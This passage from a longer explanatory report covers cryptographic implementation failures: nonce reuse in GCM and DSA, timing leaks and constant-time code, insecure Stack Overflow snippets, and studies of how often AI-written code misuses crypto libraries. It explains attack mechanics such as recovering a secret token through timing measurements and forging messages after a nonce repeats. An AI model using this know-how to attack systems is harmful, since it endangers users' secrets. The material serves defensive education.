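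Each of these keys could encrypt and sign correctly, and its owner had nothing to compare it with. Heninger and colleagues write that the patterns would have been hard to detect without a view of the whole internet. They saw no reason to doubt most keys that people generate on ordinary computers.

The problem has since shrunk. *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices*, by Hastings, Fried and Heninger, reports that Linux's developers patched the start-up fault. But in 2016 the same researchers could still factor 313,000 of 81 million distinct RSA keys, according to *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era*. Bitsight's *The Impact of Flawed Pseudorandom Number Generators in Network Devices* reports that in yearly samples of 10 million keys, the number sharing a prime fell from over 20,000 in 2015 to about 1,200 in 2021.

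Most of the SSH private keys recovered in the 2012 survey were exposed by a different mistake, reusing a secret number in DSA signatures. DSA, a signature system, needs a fresh secret number for every signature. If a signer uses the same number for two different messages, anyone can compute the private key from the two signatures. This exposed 105,728 SSH hosts. Unlike a GCM nonce, which only has to be new, the secret number in DSA must also be unpredictable.

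### What a repeated nonce gives away

When two messages share a key and a nonce, the XOR of their GCM ciphertexts equals the XOR of the messages. Suppose the messages are "Pay Alice 100 dollars" and "Pay Carol 100 dollars". Identical characters give zero, so the result is zero in 16 of the 21 positions, and an eavesdropper learns that the messages differ in only five letters. Alice, who knows the first message, can work out the second by XORing the first with that result. At the first letter of the name, the result is 2, and XORing 2 with the code for A, 65, gives 67, the code for C.

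The damage to authentication goes further. GCM computes the tag *t* for a ciphertext *c* in two steps. It first combines *c* with a secret value *h*, which is the same for every message under the key, and then hides the result with a mask that depends on the nonce:

*t* = *F*(*h*, *c*) ⊕ mask(nonce).

If two messages have the same nonce, the masks are equal and cancel:

*t*₁ ⊕ *t*₂ = *F*(*h*, *c*₁) ⊕ *F*(*h*, *c*₂).

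An eavesdropper can see everything in this equation except *h*. *F* is a polynomial in *h*, so the equation has a limited number of solutions and the attacker can usually find the right one. Repeating a nonce leaks text only from the messages that share it. But *h* stays the same until the key changes, so one repeated nonce lets an attacker forge ciphertexts for as long as the key is in use.

### How often random nonces collide

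Even a perfect generator can repeat itself. A standard GCM nonce has 96 bits, so two random nonces match with probability 2⁻⁹⁶. Among *n* messages there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and for 2³² messages, about 4.3 billion, that comes to roughly 2⁶³ pairs. The chance that any pair matches is therefore about

2⁶³ × 2⁻⁹⁶ = 2⁻³³,

or one in 8.6 billion. A service that sends 1,000 messages a second takes about 50 days to reach this number. Doubling the number of messages quadruples the risk, so after 2⁴⁰ messages the chance is about 2⁻¹⁷, or one in 131,000. A busy service should change its key long before then.

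The estimate holds only if every nonce is independent and all 2⁹⁶ values are equally likely. A poorly seeded generator breaks that assumption, and its nonces can collide after a few hundred messages even though each is 96 bits long.

### What a simple check can find

A developer can test for nonce reuse by encrypting twice and comparing:

```
assert nonce(encrypt(key, text)) != nonce(encrypt(key, text))
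```

This check catches the twelve zero bytes in version 2 of the encryption example but misses programs whose nonces change predictably. A second check is to restart the program with the same key and compare the first nonce of each run.

| How the program chooses nonces | Two messages in one run | First message of two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve zero bytes | Same | Same |
| One random value, drawn at start-up and reused | Same | Different |
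| A counter that begins at zero in every run | Different | Same |
| A general-purpose generator with a fixed seed | Different | Same |
| A general-purpose generator with the process ID as its seed | Different | Usually different |
| A fresh value from a secure random generator | Different | Different |

Only the last program is safe, but the one above it will usually pass both checks, so someone has to read the code to tell them apart.

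A predictable nonce can be safe for GCM. A counter that never repeats a value is fine, as long as two machines with the same key do not both start from zero. CBC, an older encryption mode, needs an unpredictable starting value, so using a counter there would be insecure, and comparing two runs would not reveal the problem.

Compilers cannot rule out nonce reuse either. A compiler can check a nonce's length at each call because the length is part of its type. But whether the nonce is new depends on every earlier encryption under that key, including those in previous runs and on other machines, and the source code does not record them. In Rust, a library can make the compiler reject a second use of the same nonce object, but a program can still create another object with the same bytes. Reuse can also follow a correct call to a secure generator. Elsayed and colleagues found an AI-written program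 that generated a good nonce and then encrypted twice with it.

### Salts and seeds

A salt, the value that makes equal passwords hash differently, can be public but should differ for every user. A test that creates two accounts with the same password and compares the stored hashes will catch a fixed salt. A salt derived from the username passes this test because it differs between accounts, but an attacker can work it out in advance. The attacker can then hash likely passwords for a known user before stealing the database, and find a match as soon as they have it.

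Seeds need to be secret and unpredictable, but functional testing can encourage developers to use seeds that are neither. A test that expects one exact output will pass reliably only if the program's random values repeat, so developers often fix the seed during testing. If the fixed seed stays in the released program, every test still passes, but anyone who reads the code can reproduce the keys.

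## Why does a timing leak leave every output correct?

A program can give the right answer every time and still reveal a secret through how long it takes. Suppose a website gives each customer a secret 16-byte token and checks it on every request with this function:

```
early_exit_equal(guess, secret):
    for i = 0 to 15:
        if guess[i] != secret[i]:
            return false
    return true
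```

The function stops at the first byte that differs. A guess with a wrong first byte takes one comparison, while a guess with the right first byte takes at least two, so the refusal comes very slightly later. An attacker who can measure that difference can work out the token one byte at a time. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the attacker needs at most

16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses.

Without the timing information, the attacker might need up to 2¹²⁸ guesses. With it, the attacker has to repeat each guess many times because real measurements are noisy, but even a million repetitions of each guess would take only about 2³² requests.

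No functional test can find this fault. The function returns the correct answer for all 2²⁵⁶ combinations of guess and secret, so a suite that tried every one of them would pass. The usual repair is to look at every byte before answering:

```
full_equal(guess, secret):
    difference = 0
    for i = 0 to 15:
        difference = difference | (guess[i] ^ secret[i])
    return difference == 0
```

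The ^ operator is XOR, which gives zero only when the two bytes are equal, and | keeps every 1 bit that has appeared so far. The loop always runs 16 times. For every input, full_equal returns the same answer as early_exit_equal, but it does more work, so a developer who knows nothing about timing attacks has good reason to prefer the leaking version.

*DALC-CT* (Njungle, Kayang and colleagues, 2026) traces timing attacks to 1996, when Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could recover secret keys from RSA and other systems by carefully timing their operations. Brumley and colleagues later recovered a key from OpenSSL's RSA decryption over a network.

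### What constant-time code means

Programmers call full_equal constant-time code, meaning code that doesn't behave differently because of a secret. The name is a little misleading, because the running time can still vary with the length of the message and with whatever else the computer is doing.

To state this exactly, let *L*(*p*, *s*) be a record of what a program does when it runs on public input *p* and secret *s*. The record lists every branch the program takes, every memory address it uses, and the inputs to every operation whose duration depends on its inputs. The program is constant-time if, for every *p* and any two secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂,

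*L*(*p*, *s*₁) = *L*(*p*, *s*₂).

In *CT-LLVM*, Zhang and Barthe call this the strict policy, since a looser version covers only branches and memory addresses. Like the rule for failed logins, both are 2-safety policies, but they compare the records of two runs and let the answers differ. In the token check, the guess is public, and the website can safely branch on the final yes or no because the visitor learns it anyway.

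In early_exit_equal, the leak comes from a branch. Memory addresses can leak too, because reading an address is faster when its data is in the cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. Programs often store private keys as Base64 text and convert them back to binary by looking up each character in a table, so the address they read depends on the secret character. Zhang and Barthe report that researchers found this leak in most cryptographic libraries. Nobody had run a constant-time analysis tool on the decoding step until 2021, because it doesn't encrypt anything and cryptographers had paid it little attention.

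Division is a common variable-time operation. Tsoupidi, Troubitsyna and Papadimitratos (2024) explain in *Protecting Cryptographic Libraries against Side-Channel and Code-Reuse Attacks* that a processor may finish a division sooner when the divisor is one. The KyberSlash attack exploited divisions involving secrets in implementations of Kyber, a key-agreement method designed to withstand quantum computers.

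### How a compiler can put a branch back

A compiler translates source code into the machine instructions that the processor runs. It also rearranges the code to make it faster, and this can turn constant-time source into a program that leaks.

Another fault in Kyber code, which Purnal published in 2024 under the name Clangover, shows how. Kyber converts each bit of a secret message into a number, 0 for a zero and 1665 for a one. An "if" statement would branch on the secret, so the programmers used arithmetic instead:

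```
mask = -bit
result = mask & 1665
```

If the bit is 0, the mask is all zeros and the result is 0. If the bit is 1, the mask is −1, which computers store as a row of ones, so the result is 1665. The source code never branches on the secret bit. But *Constant-Time Coding Support*, by the security company Trail of Bits, reports that Clang, a widely used compiler, turned it into machine code that tests the bit and jumps over an instruction if the bit is 0.

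The company describes how this happens on ordinary PC processors. An early compiler stage replaces the mask arithmetic with a general instruction that selects one of two values. A later stage translates this into a conditional move, which takes the same time whichever value it selects. Another stage may then replace the conditional move with a jump, because a jump can be faster when the processor guesses its direction correctly.

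This isn't a compiler bug in the usual sense, because the compiler preserves the program's results, as it must. Functional tests check those results, so they pass before and after compilation.

JavaScript programmers have even less control, because the leak can be in the software that runs their code. The developer Soatok described a recent case in a post that Miss Moth (2026) republished as *V8 Runtime Side-Channel Vulnerability in constant-time-js*. Soatok, who knew the subject well, had written a small library to demonstrate constant-time techniques, including branch-free functions that use a mask to choose between two values. In August 2026, Yayu Wang, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, reported that these functions leaked when they ran on V8, a widely used JavaScript engine. The library converted the secret condition to true or false, and V8's built-in routine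 for that conversion branches on the value. V8 also stores its "true" and "false" objects in different parts of memory, so reading each one leaves a different trace in the cache. Soatok confirmed the leak and wrote a patch, which removed the leak in Wang's tests. Soatok had always warned people not to use the library in production, and no public package depended on it.

In *Breaking Bad* (2024), Schneider, Dutly and Čapkun systematically looked for leaks introduced by compilers. According to Trail of Bits' conference slides, *Constant-Time Coding Support in LLVM* (2025), they ran 44,604 experiments on production cryptographic libraries and found vulnerabilities that compilers had introduced. The slides put the number of libraries at eight, but a blog post from the same company puts it at 19. Both of the main open-source compiler families, GCC and LLVM (which includes Clang), introduced vulnerabilities.

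Developers can prevent this in several ways, each with a drawback. They can write the sensitive lines directly in machine instructions, but these work on only one type of processor. They can switch off optimisation, but this slows down the rest of the program. Or they can disguise the mask so that the compiler doesn't simplify it, but the next version of the compiler may simplify it anyway.

Trail of Bits has proposed a more lasting solution for LLVM. In *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025), the company presents a function that a programmer calls to choose between two values:

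```
result = __builtin_ct_select(condition, a, b)
```

The compiler then has to keep the choice free of branches through every stage. It uses a conditional move where the processor has one and mask arithmetic elsewhere. Researchers at ETH Zürich, who worked with the company, tested the compiler on the programs from their earlier study. In the initial results, the code stayed constant-time at every optimisation level they tried, with little loss of speed.

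The function covers only branches, so a secret-dependent division or table lookup would still leak. During review, one LLVM developer argued that the compiler needs a type for secret values that allows only safe operations, because protecting one selection does not stop the compiler from mishandling the same value elsewhere. The maintainer of PuTTY, a remote login program, added that programmers also write leaks themselves, which a secret type would let the compiler reject. Others replied that such a type would take far more work and would need the selection function anyway.

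The smaller change has also been slow to arrive. In May 2026, Arsenault was still reviewing the Clang part and asking about further tests (Arsenault, 2026, *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*).

### Finding leaks in practice

The most direct way to look for a timing leak is to measure running time. The tool dudect, as Njungle and colleagues describe it, runs a function many times on different inputs and applies Welch's t-test, which compares the average times of two groups of runs. If the groups have averages *m*₁ and *m*₂, standard deviations *d*₁ and *d*₂, and *n* runs each, then

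*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*d*₁²/*n* + *d*₂²/*n*).

A *t* far from zero means chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Suppose one group averages 1,002 processor cycles and the other 1,000, with a standard deviation of 50 in both. With 1,000 runs in each group, *t* is about 0.9, which could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 runs in each, *t* is about 8.9, which chance would almost never produce.

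The same formula explains why adding a random delay doesn't repair a leak. If the delay makes the standard deviation ten times larger, an attacker needs 100 times as many measurements to get the same *t*. chosenplaintext.ca's *Beginner's Guide to Constant-Time Cryptography* points out that an attacker can overcome more noise by collecting more samples, while the defender's program gets slower each time noise is added.

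Timing measurements are taken on the real program, so they include the effects of the compiler and the processor, but other programs running on the same computer add noise that can hide a small leak. The choice of inputs can also hide a leak. Suppose a tester times early_exit_equal on one fixed secret and on random secrets, using the same unrelated guess throughout. Nearly every run in both groups will stop at the first byte, so the leak will not show up. It appears only if the guess begins with the same bytes as the fixed secret.

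Other tools avoid the noise by recording what the program does instead of timing it. Adam Langley's ctgrind repurposes a memory checker that warns when a program uses memory before anything has written to it, like the one in the Debian case. The tester marks the secret as unwritten memory, and the checker then follows it through the program and reports each branch or memory address that depends on it.

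*MCSI* (2026), which proposes a new way for two parties to agree on a key, uses this technique to audit its reference implementation. The implementation's multiplication routine had ended with a branch, and another function returned early when its input was zero. The paper states that the implementation is not constant-time and estimates that timing one run reveals about one bit of information about the size of the key.

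Because ctgrind tracks the secret, a single run can expose a leak without any comparison. But it checks only the code that runs, so it misses a leak in an error-handling path unless the test triggers the error. The result also applies only to the compiled program tested, because another compiler version might introduce a branch.

Microwalk compares runs instead. According to *ZeroLeak* (Tol and Sunar, 2023), Microwalk runs a function on a set of random inputs, records the branches and memory accesses, and calculates how much information about the input the record contains. The result is zero bits if the record is the same every time, and one bit if one branch depends on one random key bit. This helps a developer decide which leaks to fix first, but somebody has to prepare suitable inputs for each function and interpret the report.

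DALC-CT, the tool from Njungle and colleagues' 2026 paper, simplifies the comparison. It sorts machine instructions into 13 categories and counts how many of each the function executes for each secret. It treats any difference in the counts between secrets as a violation. In an early_exit_equal test with suitable guesses, for example, a longer match causes more loop iterations and therefore higher counts. The tool correctly classified all the constant-time and leaking examples the researchers tried, but these were well-known cases.

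Counting instructions misses some violations of the strict definition. A table lookup at a secret position executes the same instructions whatever the position, so the counts match even though the addresses differ. Two branches with the same mix of instructions can also look identical, because the tool ignores their order. Njungle and colleagues acknowledge that the tool doesn't directly capture cache effects or speculative execution, in which a processor guesses which way a branch will go and runs instructions ahead of time. Like Microwalk, the tool can only try a sample of the possible secrets.

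### What a proof can cover

Static tools can avoid sampling because they analyse code without running it. Zhang and Barthe's CT-LLVM tracks secrets through the form a program takes inside LLVM, between source code and machine code. If CT-LLVM can track a secret everywhere it goes and never finds it in a branch condition, a memory address or a variable-time operation, the function is constant-time in that form for every possible input.

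Zhang and Barthe ran the tool on nine cryptographic libraries. On average, it could fully analyse 36% of a library's functions, and it proved 61% of those constant-time. Together, these averages imply that about 22% of the functions were proved constant-time. The rest do not necessarily leak. The tool does not attempt a proof if a function calls code unavailable to the tool, chooses at run time which function to call, or contains hand-written machine instructions. Developers often write such instructions to stop the compiler from adding a branch, so the tool cannot analyse some of the most carefully protected code.

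The functions the tool analysed but did not prove aren't all faulty either. To save developers from marking the secrets in a whole library, it treats every input to a function as secret. A loop that runs once for each byte of a message then counts as a violation, because the number of iterations depends on the message's length, even though that length is usually public. The developer has to read the report and decide which inputs really are secret.

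The analysis runs before the compiler's last stages, which can turn selections into jumps. Zhang and Barthe found that all the leaks then known to come from LLVM involved its selection instruction, so they made their tool report any selection that depends on a secret. This catches the known problem with little extra work, but it also flags selections that the compiler would have translated safely.

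Developers of cryptographic libraries do not use these tools routinely. Zhang and Barthe cite a survey in which the developers of 15 of 27 libraries used any of them, 11 of them ctgrind. Drawing on an earlier survey, Tsoupidi and colleagues list only two of 11 popular libraries, Botan and Mbed TLS, whose compiled code is tested for timing leaks during development. The tools can be hard to install, and preparing a test sometimes takes longer than reading the code. If specialists find the tools too much trouble, someone who asks an AI model to write a token check is unlikely to use them.

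### What is known about AI-written code

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often AI-written code is constant-time. The CIPHER benchmark, by Manolov and colleagues, comes closest. It includes tasks on preventing side channels (unintended signals such as running time), and its list of faults includes comparing a secret with an ordinary equality test. But the benchmark relies on a language model to read the code and decide whether it contains a fault. The model can spot the wrong comparison function in Python because it is visible in the text. Manolov and colleagues note that their method cannot detect faults that only show up when someone runs the program or measures its side channels. It would therefore miss a leak like the one in V8, where the source code looked correct.

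In 2023, Tol and Sunar tested whether language models could repair leaks that a tool had already found. Their system ran Microwalk on compiled code, gave the leaking source to a model with carefully designed prompts, and checked the new version for correct results and leaks. On a small set of C functions with 33 known leaks, GPT-4 repaired 97% at a total cost of $1.34. GPT-3.5 repaired 62%, Google's chat-bison 56% and Meta's Llama 2 35%.

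These models are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But in 2023 a model could already write constant-time replacements when a tool located the leak and checked the result. A person who asks for a function to compare two tokens normally provides neither kind of help, and the success rate for repairs doesn't measure how often the model would choose full_equal over early_exit_equal on its own.

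## What did research on Stack Overflow find about copied security code?

People left out the same protections for years before they had AI assistants. The 88% misuse rate for Android apps comes from Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*. Their program analysed 11,748 apps from Google's app store that call cryptographic functions, and found that 10,327 broke at least one of six rules:

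- Do not encrypt in ECB mode.
- Do not use a predictable starting value for CBC encryption.
- Do not use a constant encryption key.
- Do not use a constant salt when turning a password into a key.
- Do not use fewer than 1,000 iterations for that step.
- Do not give the secure random generator a fixed seed.

A constant key is especially weak in an app because everyone who downloads the app also downloads the key. The 88% counts broken rules, not successful attacks, so a game that encrypts its high scores in ECB mode counts the same as a banking app with a constant key. iOS apps were not much better, as work cited in Feichtner's *A Comparative Study of Misapplied Crypto in Android and iOS* found problems in 82% of those checked.

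Some of this code came from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, often with short pieces of code, or snippets, that are ready to paste. When Fahl and colleagues studied certificate checks in Android apps in 2012, they interviewed developers who had left their apps open to impostor servers by pasting code from the site. They couldn't tell from interviews whether the site made code less secure or these developers would have made the same mistake without it.

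### An experiment with four sources of help

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) gave 54 Android developers the same programming tasks and controlled where each could look for help. They first published the experiment in 2016 as *You Get Where You're Looking for*. One group could use only Stack Overflow, another only Android's official documentation and a third only two books, while the fourth could use anything. Most participants were students, and 14 worked or had recently worked as programmers.

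Participants had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks:

- connect to a server over TLS, although the server's certificate had the wrong name on it;
- let other apps by the same developer use part of the app;
- store the user's login name and password on the phone;
- make a button dial customer support.

Every task had at least one secure and one insecure solution that worked. In the first task, a participant could write an exception for that one certificate or accept any certificate. The researchers confirmed beforehand that each source of help contained a secure answer, and they did not mention security in the instructions. They graded a solution for security only if it worked.

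| Permitted source | Solutions that worked | Of these, secure | Share secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 51.4% |
| Anything | 29 | 19 | 65.5% |
| Two books | 37 | 27 | 73.0% |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 85.7% |

The official documentation group had the highest percentage of working solutions that were secure, but it finished the fewest tasks. It produced 18 working, secure solutions, as many as the Stack Overflow group, which finished 14 more tasks and produced 14 more insecure solutions. The documentation group's percentage is high partly because participants who gave up left no insecure code to grade. Participants with the documentation or a book could often explain what a secure solution had to do but not write one.

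The books led to the most solutions that both worked and were secure, but only one person in the free-choice group opened one. Everyone in that group visited the official documentation, and most viewed more pages there than on Stack Overflow. As time ran out, though, they often pasted code from Stack Overflow, and their results resembled those of the group limited to Stack Overflow. Some participants pasted code they distrusted, including one who remarked, "I know this is a very bad idea." Professionals finished a median of three tasks, compared with two for the others, but their working solutions were no more secure.

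The pages participants opened help explain the result. Acar and colleagues found 41 Stack Overflow discussions relevant to the tasks, and 20 of them contained code ready to paste. In ten of those 20, all the code was insecure, and only three of the ten mentioned the security consequences. Only four participants included "secure" or "security" in a search, so most had little chance of finding a discussion that addressed the danger.

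### Tracing snippets into 1.3 million apps

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) searched 1,305,820 free Android apps for security code that also appears on Stack Overflow. Unlike a laboratory experiment, this kind of search can show how much of that code reaches the public.

Fischer and colleagues started with a March 2016 copy of all Stack Overflow posts and kept those about Android, roughly 819,000 questions and 1.17 million answers. The site formats code differently from text, so the code was easy to extract. Finding the security code was harder because snippets are often incomplete. For example, a snippet may mention an object called Configuration without showing which of several libraries it comes from. The researchers used a tool that works out the library from the surrounding code, and kept snippets that call a security library. This left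 3,834 distinct snippets.

Two reviewers then read the 1,360 snippets that came from answers, with a third to settle disagreements, and labelled 420 of them insecure. One typical insecure snippet was a very short encryption function that specified "AES" in Java without a mode, so it used ECB by default. Other snippets used readable phrases as keys, including "MyDifficultPassw", cut off at 16 characters to fit a 128-bit AES key. Of the 30 snippets on random number generation, 29 were insecure because they set the seed to a fixed string.

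A classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort new items, labeled the remaining snippets after training on the reviewers' labels. It used only the words and symbols in each snippet and how often they appeared, without analyzing what the code did. In its best trial, it identified 65 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged seven of 188 secure ones. Across the whole collection, it classified 1,161 snippets, or 30%, as insecure.

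Labelling a snippet as secure or insecure takes some guesswork when reviewers can't see the program it will end up in. The same hash function can protect a password or help a program find a record quickly, and the reviewers judged that 342 of their snippets had no security purpose. They accepted CBC mode in some settings and rejected it in others, because a known attack on it works only if the attacker can query a server. They labelled a snippet secure when it left the key length or cipher to the developer, who might choose badly.

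The last step was to look for the snippets in the apps. Apps in the store are compiled, so Fischer and colleagues translated apps and snippets into a common form in which they could compare them. This worked for 85% of the answer snippets and 67% of those from questions, and most of the others contained too many errors. For each piece of code, they recorded which instructions use the results of which others, and summarised this as a list of counts. The similarity of two lists *X* and *Y* is

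*J*(*X*, *Y*) = Σ min(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) / Σ max(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ),

which is 1 when the lists are identical. A match required at least 0.91. If a snippet's counts add up to 20, for example, an app's version whose total is higher by one still matches, at 20/21 or about 0.95. With two more, the similarity falls to 20/22, just under 0.91, and the code no longer matches.

Short pieces of unrelated code can look alike on this measure, so the app also had to contain all the snippet's constants and the names of all the security functions the snippet calls. This requirement prevents many false matches but misses some real copies. For example, the search would miss a copied snippet if the developer had replaced its example key with a different constant key, even though the app would be just as insecure as with the original key.

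### One snippet behind most of the result

Fischer and colleagues found security-related snippets from Stack Overflow in 200,672 apps, or 15.4% of those they searched. Of those 200,672 apps, 97.9% contained at least one insecure snippet, although only 30% of the snippets in the collection were insecure. The share of apps is so high mostly because one insecure snippet appeared in 180,388 apps, or 92% of those with an insecure snippet. The other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, or 3.4% of those searched.

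The dominant snippet turns off certificate checks. In Java, an object called a TrustManager decides whether to accept a server's certificate, and it refuses one by raising an error. The snippet supplies a TrustManager whose functions are empty:

```
checkServerTrusted(certificates, type):
    (no instructions)
```

An empty function never raises an error, so the app accepts every certificate.

The evidence of copying is also weakest for this snippet. Its functions are empty, with no instructions or constants to compare, so Fischer and colleagues matched it by its function names, which Java prescribes. Code from a developer who had never seen the snippet but left the same functions empty would also match. An app's users are in equal danger whether or not its developer copied the code, but the count of 180,388 can't show how many developers got it from Stack Overflow.

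The figures by purpose show where the other faults lay. An app can appear in both columns.

| Purpose of the snippet | Apps with an insecure snippet | Apps with a secure snippet |
|---|---|---|
| TLS connections | 183,268 | 441 |
| Encryption with a shared key | 21,239 | 19,452 |
| Random number generation | 8,228 | 4,100 |
| Public-key cryptography | 114 | 698 |
| Hashing | 14 | 4,012 |

Hashing probably did well because developers can get little wrong beyond choosing an outdated function. Encryption with a shared key requires them to choose a mode, a key and a starting value, and one snippet that used the insecure ECB mode appeared in 18,000 apps.

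Most matches were with code from questions, which appeared in 198,347 apps, compared with 40,786 for code from answers. People who ask for help often post code they already have, and they may have taken it from a tutorial that the app's developer also read. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that a third source could have supplied both, but they consider it unlikely because Stack Overflow was the most popular site of its kind and snippets with more views appeared in more apps. Apps also include libraries written by other people, so insecure code pasted once into a popular library can appear in thousands of apps. The study is therefore better evidence of how common the insecure code was than of how often developers copied it.

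### Votes, views and warnings

Stack Overflow users can vote and comment on posts, which ought to help readers avoid insecure code. Among the insecure answers that Fischer and colleagues found in apps, those with a security warning in the comments had an average score of 15.5, compared with 6.2 for those without one. Snippets with warnings also appeared in more apps, probably because a popular answer has more readers, including more who copy it or vote for it and a few who object. Still, many developers used the code despite the objections, and the empty TrustManager had warnings too.

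In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019), Chen, Fischer and colleagues labelled 1,429 answers containing security code and found 644 of them, or 45%, insecure. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones. They also had about twice as many views, 36,508 compared with 18,713. Older answers have had longer to collect votes and may rely on outdated methods, which could account for part of the difference. A user's reputation, which the site calculates largely from votes, was not a reliable guide to security either, since 34% of the answers from highly reputed users were insecure.

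The share of insecure code varies widely with how the code was selected. It was 30% in the 2017 study, 45% in the answers Chen and colleagues examined, and 62% (10,097 of 16,343 snippets) in the labelled collection from a follow-up by Fischer's group. None of these figures is the rate for Stack Overflow as a whole.

That follow-up, *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful!* (2019), describes a system that used a neural network to recognise insecure cryptographic snippets on the page, warn the reader and suggest secure alternatives. For more than 99% of the insecure examples, the site already had a similar snippet that did the same job securely. In a user study, participants who saw the warnings and suggestions wrote significantly more secure code for common cryptographic tasks. A later study by some of the same researchers, *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security* (Fischer, Stachelscheid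 and Grossklags, 2021), reported that developers also wrote more secure code when the search engine ranked secure examples higher, without any warning. Both results suggest that a shortage of secure code was a smaller problem for readers than not being able to tell which snippets were secure.

### Fixes that never reach the copies

Users can correct a Stack Overflow answer at any time, but the correction does not reach people who have already copied the code. *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution on Open-Source Software* (Jallow, Schilling and colleagues, 2024) compared 1.5 million snippets and their earlier versions with 11,479 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The study found outdated versions in 2,109 projects. Most of the changes to the snippets had nothing to do with security. Only 43 projects had missed a fix for a bug or vulnerability, but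 other programmers had copied those projects more than a thousand times each on average. In a press release on the science news service idw, Jallow advised developers to keep a record of the snippets they use, because no tool would alert them to a correction.

Insecure cryptographic code on Stack Overflow usually goes uncorrected. In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) located 2,370 of the snippets from Fischer and colleagues' 2017 study on the site. The original study had labelled 687 of these insecure. By September 2023, more than seven years after the original data was collected, users had fixed nine of them, or 1.3%. Jallow and Bugiel suspect that few readers know enough cryptography to notice and fix such faults.

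Warnings are far more common than repairs on the rest of the site as well. An automatic classifier found security-related comments on 3.1 million posts, but only 98,139 of those posts (about 3%) also had an edit whose description concerned security. Many editors leave the description blank, so the true share is probably higher.

Jallow and Bugiel repeated six earlier studies with newer data, and only the two by Fischer's group, on Java cryptography, held up. For those two, they could check only the old snippets because the original classifiers were unavailable. In the Python study, the share of questions with at least one insecure answer dropped from 18.1% to 4.9%. In the C and C++ study, the number of snippets with weaknesses rose from 11,748 to 30,254 in four years, but part of that rise may come from a newer version of the scanning program. Another study had introduced a tool that finds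 insecure snippets from how users revised them, and reported that 91% of the posts it flagged were insecure. When two researchers checked a sample of the newer data by hand, they agreed with the tool only 11% of the time. Large counts of insecure snippets therefore depend heavily on the program that labels them.

### Pasting from a forum and pasting from an AI

A developer who gets code from Stack Overflow or an AI model can see at once that it works, but not why a particular line was safe or unsafe where it came from. A Stack Overflow post provides some of that context, since it shows its date and author and may have a comment pointing out the fault or a better answer further down the page. An AI model's answer normally comes without any of this. The developer can question the model, which is quicker than waiting for a stranger to reply, but has to know what to ask.

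This context may not have provided much safety, at least for cryptography. Developers used snippets despite the warnings, voters favoured insecure answers, and users repaired almost none of the faulty code. Participants in the study by Acar and colleagues stopped once the program ran, much as many users of AI do.

A clearer difference is that everyone who copies a forum post starts from the same text. Researchers could search a million apps for one faulty snippet, and a single edit could protect every later reader. A model may write the same fault slightly differently for each user, leaving no original to search for or correct. However, a company that trains its model to avoid a fault can change the answers to many questions at once, which no edit on Stack Overflow could do.

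Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024) compared code from Stack Overflow and ChatGPT directly in *Just another copy and paste?* They put Java security questions from Stack Overflow to ChatGPT and scanned 108 snippets from each source with CodeQL, a static analyser. CodeQL reported 302 vulnerabilities in the Stack Overflow code and 248 in ChatGPT's, about 18% fewer, but both had more than two per snippet on average. Static analysers can flag harmless code and miss real faults, so the totals are approximate, and the models have changed so much that the comparison is now of historical interest. It does show that an early version of ChatGPT, whose answers came with no votes or comments, was already giving slightly safer code than the forum it was starting to replace.

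## How often does AI-written code misuse cryptographic interfaces?

Misuse has fallen since 2023 but is still common. When GPT-4 wrote Java programs for 12 common security functions that year, about 66% of the programs that researchers could judge misused a security library. GPT-5.5's rate on the same tasks in 2026 was 36.6%. In studies of other models and languages, rates range from 4% to 89%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted as a mistake.

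### GPT-4 on 48 Java tasks

Mousavi and colleagues wrote 48 short programming tasks, three for each of 16 security functions, and ran each one 30 times on GPT-4 in September 2023. One task reads, "Develop a Java program to generate a secret key from a user's password." They added only a note to use Java's standard libraries, and left out any hint about security to see what an ordinary developer would get.

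Of the 1,440 responses, 1,057 compiled. The researchers set aside 111 programs that did not use the library functions the task was meant to test. They searched the rest for misuse with CryptoGuard, a static analyser for Java cryptography, and by reading the code. Three developers with security experience checked the manual labels. The researchers found 20 types of misuse. Across all tasks, 68.3% of the programs contained at least one. In 23 of the 45 tasks that still had programs to judge, every program contained misuse.

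GPT-4 did worst on the less common interfaces. All 56 programs it wrote for logging in through Google or by fingerprint misused the interfaces. The current interface for checking that an Android app is unmodified was newer than GPT-4's training data, and GPT-4 never chose it.

The other 12 functions matter most here because a later study reused them. Adding up the three tasks for each function gives these results:

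| Function | Programs judged | With misuse | Commonest fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption with a shared key | 89 | 100% | ECB mode |
| The same, in CBC mode | 86 | 91% | Constant or predictable key |
| Public-key encryption | 85 | 24% | Short key |
| Digital signatures | 83 | 55% | Short key |
| Hashing | 86 | 19% | Broken hash function |
| Message authentication codes | 88 | 95% | Constant or predictable key |
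| Key derivation from a password | 69 | 86% | Predictable salt |
| Key storage | 59 | 100% | Password written into the program |
| Random numbers | 87 | 3% | Predictable seed |
| TLS sockets | 76 | 100% | No check of the server's name |
| Checking the server's name | 45 | 51% | Any name accepted |
| Checking the certificate | 27 | 100% | Any certificate accepted |

Several of these faults also appear in the Stack Overflow snippets. GPT-4 used ECB, Java's default encryption mode, in 86 of its 89 shared-key programs. Most of the certificate programs accepted any certificate, and the paper's example does so with the same empty functions that were most common in Fischer and colleagues' results.

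Java's TLS sockets check a certificate's signatures by default, but they check the name on it only if the program enables that check, and none of the 76 programs did.

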